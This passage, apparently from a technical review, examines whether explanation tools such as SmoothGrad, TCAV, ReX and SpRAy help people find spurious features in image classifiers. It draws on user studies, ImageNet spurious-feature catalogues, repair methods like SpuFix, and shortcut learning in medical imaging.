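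Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog-breed networks on the same scale of 1 to 5. The researchers randomly split them into two groups and warned only one about possible spurious features. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, some saw a list of the training pictures that had most influenced the label, and some saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines with example pictures. A control group saw only the labels. The table gives the median ratings.

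| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Flawed network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people without a warning, though the medians are slightly more encouraging. Without explanations, these people gave the flawed network the same median rating as the sound one. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, their median rating for it was a point lower, at 3, which is closer to indecision than to rejection. The median fell below the midpoint only for people who had both a warning and TCAV.

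It's also unclear how well such ratings show whether people found a flaw. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) found that people judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Someone who gives a flawed network a 3 may have missed the flaw or found it and not minded.

Sixt and colleagues therefore asked 240 people directly which features a network used. The pictures showed two kinds of invented animal built from blocks. Leg position defined the class, but colour and block shape were also related to it, and the network had learned to use both. One group saw only a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how confidently the network assigned them to each class. A second group saw counterfactuals, pictures altered to change the network's score, and a third saw concepts that a program had extracted from the network.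 The grid helped people identify the features better than the concepts did and about as well as the counterfactuals, although the counterfactuals helped with some features.

The study didn't include heat maps, and participants chose from a list of features, a hint that nobody gets with a real network. Still, sorted pictures take so little work to produce that any explanation tool should have to outperform them. Sixt and colleagues point out that Twitter's users looked at what its image-cropping program did and discovered, without any explanation tool, that it favoured white people.

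### Confirming a suspicion is easier

Suppose an engineer suspects that a network estimates bone age from a hospital's tag on the X-ray. She can pick X-rays that have the tag, make a heat map for the class that goes with it, and check whether the map highlights the tag. She must already have the tag in mind at each step. According to Adebayo and colleagues, heat maps can confirm that a network relies on a visible feature under these conditions.

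Without the suspicion, she may never look at an X-ray with a tag. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* gives the example of a network that had learned to recognize sheep by a red patch. The network labelled a sheep without the patch "cow", and Grad-CAM's map for that photograph couldn't show the cause, because the patch wasn't there. To discover such a flaw from heat maps, someone has to come across a picture with the feature, notice that the map highlights it, and recognize that it shouldn't matter. TCAV can't reveal the flaw unless the user thinks to test the right concept.

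The cowboy hat seems to be a real discovery, since nothing in the paper by Sun and colleagues suggests that they were looking for faces. It shows that at least the people who built the tool can discover a flaw this way, but not how often that happens.

In recent studies, researchers still tend to tell participants that there is something to find. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science students marked which of a network's concepts were spurious. In *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026), people with AI experience used live heat maps to look for weaknesses in programs that detect objects, such as a television remote on a cluttered desk. These studies are reasonable tests of debugging, but people search differently when they know they are looking for a fault.

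*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious features after all. But it compares explanation methods with one another, and an explanation can contain a clue that no person would notice.

### Why blur escapes heat maps

Blur was the hardest planted feature to see. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heat map with an ideal map that marked only the planted feature, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag and from 0.13 to 0.35 for those that relied on blur.

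The usual explanation, that blur has no location, doesn't apply here because only the background was blurred. The difficulty is that a heat map shows where the evidence is but not which property of those pixels matters. Even a perfect map would have highlighted the whole background, and a viewer might have concluded that the network was using the grass. Ribeiro and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2016, when they noted that showing and hiding regions can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

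Masking has the same limitation in DeepCover and ReX. Replacing a blurred patch with grey removes the grass along with the blur, and leaves the rest of the background blurred. If any blurred patch is enough for the label, ReX will return the one it ranks highest, which may show grass. To find out that blur is the cause, a user would have to suspect it already, sharpen the patch and run the network again.

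### False alarms

A strange explanation can also point to a flaw that doesn't exist. Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to pictures of dogs and made heat maps for networks that ignored it. The maps still resembled the ideal map of the tag, with similarity scores of 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for networks that relied on it. With plain gradients, the network that ignored the tag scored higher, 0.76 against 0.71. Someone who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it.

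All of these maps came from gradient methods. A sufficient explanation should be less prone to this error, because the tag would have to produce the label with everything else masked, and a network that ignores tags would not be expected to respond that way. But masking can also produce strange explanations, and nobody has measured how often those would lead an engineer to reject a sound network.

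### Can people predict or catch mistakes?

Many user studies test whether explanations help people predict a model's answers or notice when it is wrong. Baer, Zhang and colleagues varied the accuracy of the explanations themselves in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). They showed 200 people line graphs with highlighted regions and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each graph. The highlights covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the region that the AI used. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, people predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

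Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants predicted much better than chance, so a modest improvement in a ranking may make no difference to the people who use it. Some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern when explaining what the AI was using, so good predictions don't prove that someone has found the flaw.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that an AI's answers improved people's accuracy on a visual reasoning task, but that adding heat maps, written explanations or probabilities had no detectable benefit. People who saw written explanations from a language model recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw a probability instead. The differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance, so this is only weak evidence that a fluent explanation can make errors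 harder to catch.

Explanations are more useful when they supply information people lack. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two studies of text. Explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive writing, which is hard to do unaided. They barely helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because readers could already see most of what the explanations showed.

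Studies with doctors show a similar pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map, but the second gain wasn't significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI support raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and explanations again added no significant gain. But *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that accuracy among 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% to 82.7% when they saw explanations as well as predictions. All three studies measured how accurately doctors diagnosed patients, which could improve without the doctors learning anything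 about a flaw in the network.

Another task from Colin and colleagues may be the most relevant to the cowboy hat. They again asked people to predict the network's labels, this time for ImageNet photographs, half of which it had mislabelled. Overall, none of the six explanation methods did better than showing no explanation. Grad-CAM, the most helpful method for wolves and huskies, was the least helpful here. Measures of how faithfully a map reflects the network didn't predict whether the map would help people. Explanations that reveal one crude rule may be much less useful for an ordinary network with many classes and many kinds of evidence.

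### Sensible explanations can reassure too much

People who treat an odd explanation as a warning will probably treat a sensible one as a sign that nothing is wrong. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested whether that inference is safe, using chest X-rays and no human participants. The heat maps changed when the networks moved to another hospital, but didn't identify which labels were wrong. For one network, the relation between a plausible map and a correct label reversed from one hospital to another.

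The same study points out that some maps can't serve as a second opinion. In a network that ends by averaging its features over the picture, the class activation map, a close relative of Grad-CAM, is the class score spread out over locations:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ M(i) + b

Here M(i) is the map's value at location i, n is the number of locations and b is a constant. Averaging the map gives back the score, so the map contains no independent evidence that the label is right. An explanation from ReX isn't independent evidence either, because ReX builds it entirely from labels the same network returns.

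People may also like explanations most when they already agree with them and so need them least. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians who diagnosed genetic conditions from faces found the AI's support especially useful when it matched their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their overall performance. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* also cites a randomized study in which explanations did not offset the harm that a systematically biased model did to clinicians' decisions.

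A single sufficient explanation, such as the racket in the tennis photograph, carries a similar risk. People can also miss a flaw by chance. If a network relies on the face in one out of every 20 cowboy hat photographs, someone who checks ten at random has only a 40% chance of seeing such a case.

### Striking examples

Researchers usually show explanations that make a point. Chockler's slides illustrate the detection of misclassifications with two pictures, the husky and the cowboy hat. The husky shows well what an explanation can reveal, but it comes from a classifier that its makers trained to fail. An audience can't learn from either picture how many unremarkable explanations someone would have to look through to find another like it.

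Selecting the strangest explanations can make a rare error by the tool look like a flaw in the network. Suppose a tool produces a misleading explanation for one picture in 200, and the network has no flaw. Someone who looks through 500 pictures still has a 92% chance of finding at least one strange explanation to present. The example would be genuine output from the tool, but weak evidence about the network.

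Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a more systematic way to choose. Their method, submodular pick, gives each feature a weight I that is larger if the feature matters in many explanations. It then looks for a small set V of examples with the highest coverage:

coverage(V) = sum of I(j) over every feature j that appears in at least one explanation in V

Each feature counts toward coverage only once, so a second example that shows the same features adds nothing. The program repeatedly adds the example that raises coverage most, until it has as many as a person has time to inspect. In a test with text classifiers, people who saw examples chosen this way were much better at picking the classifier that would work on new data than people who saw random examples.

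Ribeiro and colleagues left the problem open for photographs. The word "snow" is the same feature in every document, but a patch of snow in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another. A program would first have to group similar patches, for example by colour. A set chosen to cover unusual features will also make them look more common than they are, so a random sample is better for estimating how often a network relies on faces.

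### The missing study of ReX

No controlled user study of responsibility-based explanations appears to exist. Chockler and colleagues compare ReX with other tools on technical measures, including overlap with outlines people drew around objects. None of these measures shows whether people who see an explanation find flaws. The closest evidence is an experiment by Shitole and colleagues, in which graphs of several sufficient explanations helped students predict which partly covered picture would score higher. Those students weren't looking for spurious features, and the explanations didn't come from ReX.

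ReX may be better or worse than a heat map at helping people find flaws. A small cut-out of a face is easier to read than colours spread over a whole photograph, and the viewer doesn't have to guess where the important part ends. But an explanation made of 20 scattered pixels may mean nothing to the viewer, and a cut-out removes surroundings that might help the viewer recognize what it shows.

A useful study would use several networks, some with a planted feature and some without. The planted features should include a tag, which has a clear location, and blur, which is harder to isolate. The researchers would check that each flawed network really uses its feature, as Adebayo and colleagues did. Participants should be people who test classifiers at work, and the researchers shouldn't tell them whether a network has a flaw.

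Each participant would see the same randomly chosen, correctly labelled photographs, with one of five additions:

- nothing except the labels
- a grid of further photographs, sorted by the network's score
- a Grad-CAM or LIME heat map
- ReX's responsibility map
- one or more sufficient explanations from ReX

Using only correct labels would remove the clue that helped 12 students guess that snow mattered before they saw LIME. Showing the map and the extracted explanation to separate groups would test which of ReX's outputs is useful, if either is.

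Participants would then write in their own words what the network relies on, because a multiple-choice list would reveal the answer. Judges who don't know which group each participant was in would mark whether the answer names the planted feature. Participants should also predict the labels for new pictures, such as one with the feature but not the object. Researchers would use the sound networks to measure the rate of false alarms, since a tool could otherwise look effective just by making everyone suspicious.

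If 20% of people found the flaw from the labels alone, the study would need about 80 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. The five groups would need about 400 people in total, twice as many as in the 2022 study. Detecting smaller improvements, or getting separate results for each planted feature, would require more people.

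## How can one suspicious image become a tested claim about the model?

To test the suspicion that Xception relies on faces when it labels cowboy hats, an engineer has to turn it into a claim about photographs nobody has examined yet. For example, the claim might be that Xception labels bareheaded people "cowboy hat" more often when a shadow crosses the forehead than when the face is evenly lit. She has to collect more suspicious cases, work out what they have in common, change only that feature, and measure how often the label changes. If the results support the claim, she can try to repair the network and then repeat the measurement.

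### Can the size of an explanation serve as an alarm?

People often overlook flaws in explanations, so an automatic alarm would make it easier to collect cases. The alarm could use the size of the sufficient explanation. For *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake ran ReX on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with 15 networks, three from each of five families. They had human labels for 500 of the pictures. The table gives the average explanation size, as a share of the picture, for one network from each family.

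| Network | Accuracy | Size when the label is correct | Size when the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA Giant | 89.4% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Large | 88.0% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| ViT Large | 90.0% | 9.8% | 11.1% |
| ResNet152-B A2 | 84.2% | 13.6% | 18.7% |
| Inception V3 | 80.0% | 23.1% | 27.1% |

Wrong labels had larger explanations on average in all 15 networks. After adjusting for differences between the networks, Kelly and colleagues put the gap at 2.6 percentage points of the picture's area, with a standard error of 0.4. They found a similar gap of 3.3 points on 50 pictures from another dataset, Caltech-256. The effect seems real, but they call it small and warn that its practical use may be limited.

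The difference in explanation size between correct and wrong labels is too small to flag individual pictures. An explanation that covers 12% of the picture is typical of ConvNeXt-V2 Large when it is wrong, but smaller than average for ResNet152-B A2 when it is right. An engineer could compare each network only with itself, as Kelly and colleagues suggest, but sizes also vary widely from picture to picture, with a typical spread of about 12 percentage points implied by the standard error. If the sizes followed a bell curve with that spread, a wrong label would have a larger explanation than a correct one only 56% of the time. A threshold that flagged the largest tenth of the explanations behind correct labels would catch about 14% of the wrong labels. Roughly one in five flagged pictures would have a wrong label, compared with one in seven of all pictures.

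The alarm is untested on subtle misclassifications, where the label is correct but the evidence for it is bad. The study sorted pictures only by whether the label was right, so its averages can't show whether these cases have unusual explanations. There is also no reason to expect an explanation based on a spurious feature to need more pixels, since a small tag in the corner could need far fewer than the object itself.

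Disagreement between networks isn't a useful warning sign either, because it is so common. The average Dice coefficient between the explanations of the best networks from different families was only 0.14 to 0.30. For one photograph of a seashell, ResNet152's explanation was in a completely different part of the image from the other networks' explanations.

One misclassification in the study shows how easily an explanation can suggest the wrong hypothesis. ImageNet labels the picture "grey fox", but all the best-performing networks labelled it "hyena". Their explanations cluster around the middle and rear of the body. None includes the tail, although its black stripe and black tip help people recognize a grey fox.

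These networks could use tails regularly and still produce explanations that leave them out. The explanations are for the label "hyena", so they should contain whatever looks like a hyena, and a fox's tail doesn't. To test whether a network ignores tails, someone would have to take photographs that it correctly labels "grey fox", edit the tails, and count how many labels change. Checking the human label first would also help, since some of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

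### Sorting heat maps into groups

A more promising approach is to look for patterns across all the pictures of a class. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) did this in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, using PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs and 20 classes. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of program that summarizes small patches of texture and passes the summary to a linear model. The two recognized horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%.

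The neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's were hottest in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag at the bottom, often in that corner, which nobody had noticed when putting the benchmark together. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognized the horse, but the neural network was almost unaffected. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the older classifier labelled the car "horse".

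They also developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which sorts heat maps automatically. It makes a heat map for every picture in a class, shrinks the maps to the same size, and links each one to the maps most similar to it. A matrix W records the links, with 1 for a linked pair and 0 otherwise, and a diagonal matrix D records how many links each map has. SpRAy then computes the eigenvalues of

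L = D − W

or of a rescaled version of it. Each completely separate group of maps adds one eigenvalue of exactly 0. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so SpRAy looks for several eigenvalues close to 0 followed by a sudden jump. A person then has to inspect only a few groups, not hundreds of maps.

SpRAy found four groups for the older classifier's horses. One showed horses with riders, another showed hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two showed the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. The tag probably formed two groups because its position changes when pictures of different shapes are shrunk to the same size. SpRAy groups maps by where the heat is, which works well for tags in a corner but may work less well for faces, which can be anywhere in a photograph.

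SpRAy also revealed a flaw in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they checked its heat maps by hand. The network accepts only square pictures, so they had filled the gaps at the edges by repeating the border pixels. In pictures of aeroplanes, this usually produced a strip of plain blue, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. Filling the gaps differently strongly changed its output.

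### Catalogues of ImageNet's spurious features

Two teams searched ImageNet more systematically by starting from a network's internal features. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) used the 2,048 values, or features, that a ResNet-50 computes just before its class scores. The network was a "robust" version, trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because the features of such networks more often correspond to things that people recognize. For each class, the study selected the five features that contributed most to the score on average. Paid workers then looked at the pictures that activated each feature most strongly and judged whether the feature represented the object, a separate object or the background.

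The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features, across 93 of the 232 classes, to be spurious. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. The overall share may not apply to the rest of ImageNet, because Singla and Feizi deliberately included classes on which networks do especially well or badly.

They then tested whether an ordinary ResNet-50 relied on the same features. For each feature, they took the 65 training pictures of the class that activated it most and added random noise to the relevant area:

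x + σ(z ⊙ m)

Here x is the picture, z is the noise, σ is its strength, and m is a mask with values near 1 on the feature and near 0 elsewhere. The method uses noise rather than black patches because black patches would have produced out-of-distribution images.

The network labelled 95.4% of the pictures of drakes (male ducks) correctly. Adding noise to any of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to features of the bird itself, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. This test gives much stronger evidence than a heat map because it measures what happens when a feature changes. But it doesn't show that the network would label an empty pond "drake".

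Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, tested that kind of prediction. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to produce the class's label when the object is absent. They also started from a robust ResNet50, but looked for combinations of internal features that vary together within a class. This splits the class score into separate contributions:

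f(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

Each α measures one pattern, such as the presence of a bird feeder in photographs of hummingbirds. To see what a pattern represented, the researchers started with a plain grey image and altered it to increase that α. If the resulting image showed a feeder and no bird, and the network confidently labelled it "hummingbird", the pattern was probably harmful.

One person reviewed ten patterns for each of the 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, and a second person checked the results. They agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes. For example, a bird feeder was clearly visible in 15% of the hummingbird training pictures and partly visible in another 15%.

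Neuhaus and colleagues then searched OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs, for pictures that showed the feature without the object. They found bird feeders that networks labelled "hummingbird", graffiti labelled "freight car" and plants labelled "koala". Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the networks still labelled these pictures "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Three ordinary networks made the same mistakes as the robust one, which suggests that the mistakes come largely from the training pictures.

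For a larger test set, they collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features, keeping a photograph only if at least two of four networks mislabeled it. The set is therefore useful for comparing networks, but not for measuring how often an ordinary photograph of a feeder gets the label "hummingbird". To measure how often Xception mislabels bareheaded people, an engineer would need photographs chosen without regard to how Xception labels them.

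### Letting other models name the suspects

These catalogues took many hours of human work, and newer tools automate more of it. *SpurLens* (2025) uses the language model GPT-4 to list objects and background elements that often appear in pictures of a class. GPT-4 then answers three questions about each suggestion: whether it can exist without the object, whether it is part of the object, and whether almost every instance of it comes with the object. For cowboy hats, "horse" should pass all three checks. The tool was built to test models that handle both text and pictures, but its suggestions could also be used for a plain classifier.

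The list contains only features that a language model is likely to propose and an object detector can find. *SpurLens* excludes sunlight, for example, so it probably wouldn't suggest a shadow across the forehead. *SPELUNKA* (2026) starts from the pictures instead. It captions them and uses a language model to look for associations that nobody specified in advance. This should find more unexpected associations, but only with features that the captions mention.

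*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, calculating how a classifier's internal concepts would have to change to correct each of its mistakes. Suppose a classifier relies on faces to recognize cowboy hats. Strengthening its "face" concept would help when it misses a hat on a peg, and weakening the concept would help when it labels a bareheaded man "cowboy hat". A concept that fits this pattern is probably a spurious feature.

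The method needs only ordinary class labels, not labels for spurious features. But it depends on the model's mistakes, so if every cowboy hat in the data appears on a suitable face, it may find nothing. Singla and Feizi had already raised this objection to earlier methods that learn from failures.

This work is still necessary for larger models. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 models that connect pictures with text, from 16 families. As the biases became more complex, larger models and more training data no longer brought consistent improvements.

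### Changing only the suspected feature

Once there is a suspect, the most direct test is to change it and leave everything else alone. Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, in *CDeepEx*, did this with a network that sorted portraits into blonde women, dark-haired women and dark-haired men. It was 95% accurate. To find out what separated the classes, they used an autoencoder, a program that compresses a picture into a short code z and rebuilds the picture from it. Starting from a portrait's code z₀, they searched for the nearest code that met two conditions:

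minimize ‖z − z₀‖², subject to P(dark-haired woman) = P(blonde woman) > P(dark-haired man)

The difference between the two pictures is a counterfactual explanation, because it shows what would have to change for the network to score both labels equally. The pictures differed mainly in the eyes. An earlier method, which lacked the condition about the third class, altered most of the face and moved the portrait towards "man".

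Feghahati and colleagues then lightened the eyes in a photograph of a dark-haired woman and concluded that the network had learned eye colour, not hair colour. The output changed in the direction this implies, but too little to support the conclusion. In their plots, even with the lightest eyes, the probability of "dark-haired woman" stays above 90% and that of "blonde woman" stays below 10%. Eye colour evidently affected the output, but the network may have relied much more on hair. A better test would use many portraits and also change the hair without changing the eyes.

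A more convincing result came from a network trained on handwritten digits in which every 8 had a grey square in the corner. The network recognized only 5% of 8s without the square, but labelled 77% of other digits "8" when they had it. When used to explain why another digit wasn't classified as an 8, the explanation method also showed the square as the missing evidence.

Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, change a property in small steps. An image-editing program follows an instruction such as "make the fur darker", and a setting controls how strongly it does so. The network labels the picture at every step, and its average sensitivity is

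S = (1/n) Σₓ |∇ₓF(Iₓ)|

where Iₓ is the picture with the property at level x, F is the network's output, ∇ₓF is the rate at which the output changes with x, and n is the number of steps. Absolute values keep increases and decreases from cancelling out. As someone's hair changes from brown to grey to white, for example, an age classifier might first raise its estimate and then lower it again, because some young people have white or platinum hair. A simple comparison of the first and last pictures could miss this.

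Penzel and Denzler trained one network on cats and dogs of all colours, another on dark cats and light dogs, and a third on light cats and dark dogs. They then darkened the fur of a light-coloured dog in an image. Both biased networks changed their labels, while the unbiased one kept the label "dog". Darkening the background changed none of the labels.

But the sensitivity scores for this one picture were misleading. The unbiased network scored 0.0099, almost as high as the biased ones, which scored 0.0109 and 0.0110. The difference became clear only when Penzel and Denzler averaged over all the dark-furred cats in the test set, which gave 0.0015 for the unbiased network and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones. So even a careful edit of one picture may not be enough to show that a network is biased.

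An editing program can also change more than the user asked for. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* objects that such programs explain one black box with another, so it can be hard to tell whether the classifier or the editor caused a change in the label. Penzel and Denzler point out that people can at least inspect the edited pictures, and report some failed edits.

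Real photographs avoid the problem. In another experiment, Penzel and Denzler photographed toy animals on a turntable to see how their orientation affected a model's output. The cowboy hat claim would be just as easy to test this way. Someone could photograph the same people with and without a hat, and with and without a lamp casting a shadow on the forehead, then compare how often Xception labels them "cowboy hat" in each case. Using many people would keep one unusual face from deciding the result.

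### Repair and retesting

Chockler's slide recommends retraining, which usually requires new pictures or new labels. SpuFix, the repair that Neuhaus and colleagues propose, needs neither. Because they had already split each class score into separate contributions, they could cancel the spurious ones whenever they raised the score:

f_fixed(x) = f(x) − Σ max(α(x), 0)

The sum covers only the patterns that people had marked as spurious. A bird feeder can then no longer raise the "hummingbird" score through a marked pattern. For other networks, SpuFix searches for the internal direction that most closely follows the same pattern across the training pictures.

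To measure the effect, they calculated how often a real picture of the class gets a higher probability than a picture that shows only the spurious feature. The ideal score is 1.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
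| EVA-G CLIP | 89.8% | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The repair clearly helped the robust ResNet50. The other improvements were small, and ConvNeXt-L closed only about 8% of its gap to a perfect score. Even the largest gain may be somewhat inflated, because Neuhaus and colleagues had used the same α values to find the test pictures. A fairer retest would use independently collected pictures.

The repair caused a small loss of accuracy. Some of the new errors were in classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", where cropping had often removed the object from the test picture and the network had been using the surroundings to get the label right. Someone judging the repair by accuracy alone would have counted these errors as damage.

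More varied training also seems to help. Bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus have their own classes in ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of the benchmark. Networks first trained on it generally scored higher, at 0.893 to 0.921 before any repair, but still relied heavily on spurious features for some classes, such as "flagpole" and "bookshop". For cowboy hats, adding a class for faces or including many bareheaded people in the training pictures might help.

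The test should be repeated each time the network is retrained, because a network that passes after one round of training may fail after the next. Penzel and Denzler trained several networks to judge whether people were young, and after every round they edited a photograph of one young person to make the hair grey. The effect of this edit on a DenseNet rose and fell sharply even late in training, although the network labelled the unedited photograph correctly every time.

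### Medical images and other hospitals

In medicine, a network may have to work at hospitals that supplied none of its training data. In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources as their training data but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Heat maps and edited images suggested that the networks were using spurious features, such as the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

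The X-rays with and without COVID-19 came largely from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues also warned that good results at a new hospital don't prove sound reasoning, because its X-rays may contain the same spurious features. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, an earlier pneumonia detector with a similar problem worked poorly across hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital an X-ray came from.

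The stroke network in *3D ReX* may have the same weakness. Its 655 scans of stroke patients came from one collection and its 581 healthy scans from another. The network was 97% accurate on 124 held-out scans, but these came from the same two collections. The researchers aligned all the scans to a common template, removed the skulls and rescaled the brightness, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of the differences between the collections.

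When ReX used patches of a healthy scan as the masking value, it highlighted an area away from the stroke damage. The researchers suggest that the network may use a complex set of brain regions, which could lead to new biological insights. But it may also be recognizing which collection a scan came from. The researchers could test the network on healthy scans from the machines that produced the stroke scans. If it labels many of those "stroke", the collection is probably the reason. They would also need stroke scans from a hospital in neither collection, and the study includes no such test.

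Penzel and Denzler tested a known spurious feature in skin photographs, the colourful patches that appear beside some harmless moles but have nothing to do with them. They trained four types of network on data in which half of the harmless moles had patches, and again on data without patches. They then gradually blended patches into photographs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. As the patches became more visible, the average prediction of a ResNet18 trained on the biased data changed from melanoma to harmless. Its sensitivity score was 0.00531, compared with 0.00061 for the version trained without patches, and the other three types showed the same pattern. The test used ten melanoma photographs with five patches each, and the networks had labelled all the photographs correctly before the edit. The test shows convincingly what these networks had learned, but not how often patches cause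 missed melanomas in clinics.

In that experiment the researchers already knew what to change. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* uses ReX to search for a suitable change. The method starts with a picture that the network labels healthy and finds the most similar picture that the network labels diseased. ReX has already extracted an explanation for the diseased picture. The method places a small rectangle on the healthy picture and gradually moves the pixel values inside it towards the values in that explanation. If the label doesn't change, the method tries a larger rectangle.

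With complete explanations, this edit changed the label for 85% of 560 brain scans and 67% of 277 skin photographs, and the edited pictures stayed close to the originals by the study's measures. Two methods that generate new pictures usually had to make larger changes. One of them turned very different brain scans into nearly identical ones, so its pictures give little information about any particular patient.

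In one example, the network had missed a tumour, and a small edit made it give the label "tumour". Such an edit need not look like disease. If a meaningless grey smudge changes the label, the developers want the user to know. But the program keeps trying edits until one changes the label, so one successful edit is only another suspicious image. To make a claim about the network, someone would have to apply the same smudge to many new scans and compare its effect with that of smudges of the same size but different brightness.

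The brain scans came from five institutions in the United States, but the training and test data were split by patient, not by institution. The 85% therefore doesn't show whether the same edits would work on scans from a new hospital. A good first check would be to hold out one institution at a time, retrain the network on the other four, and repeat the edits on the fifth.
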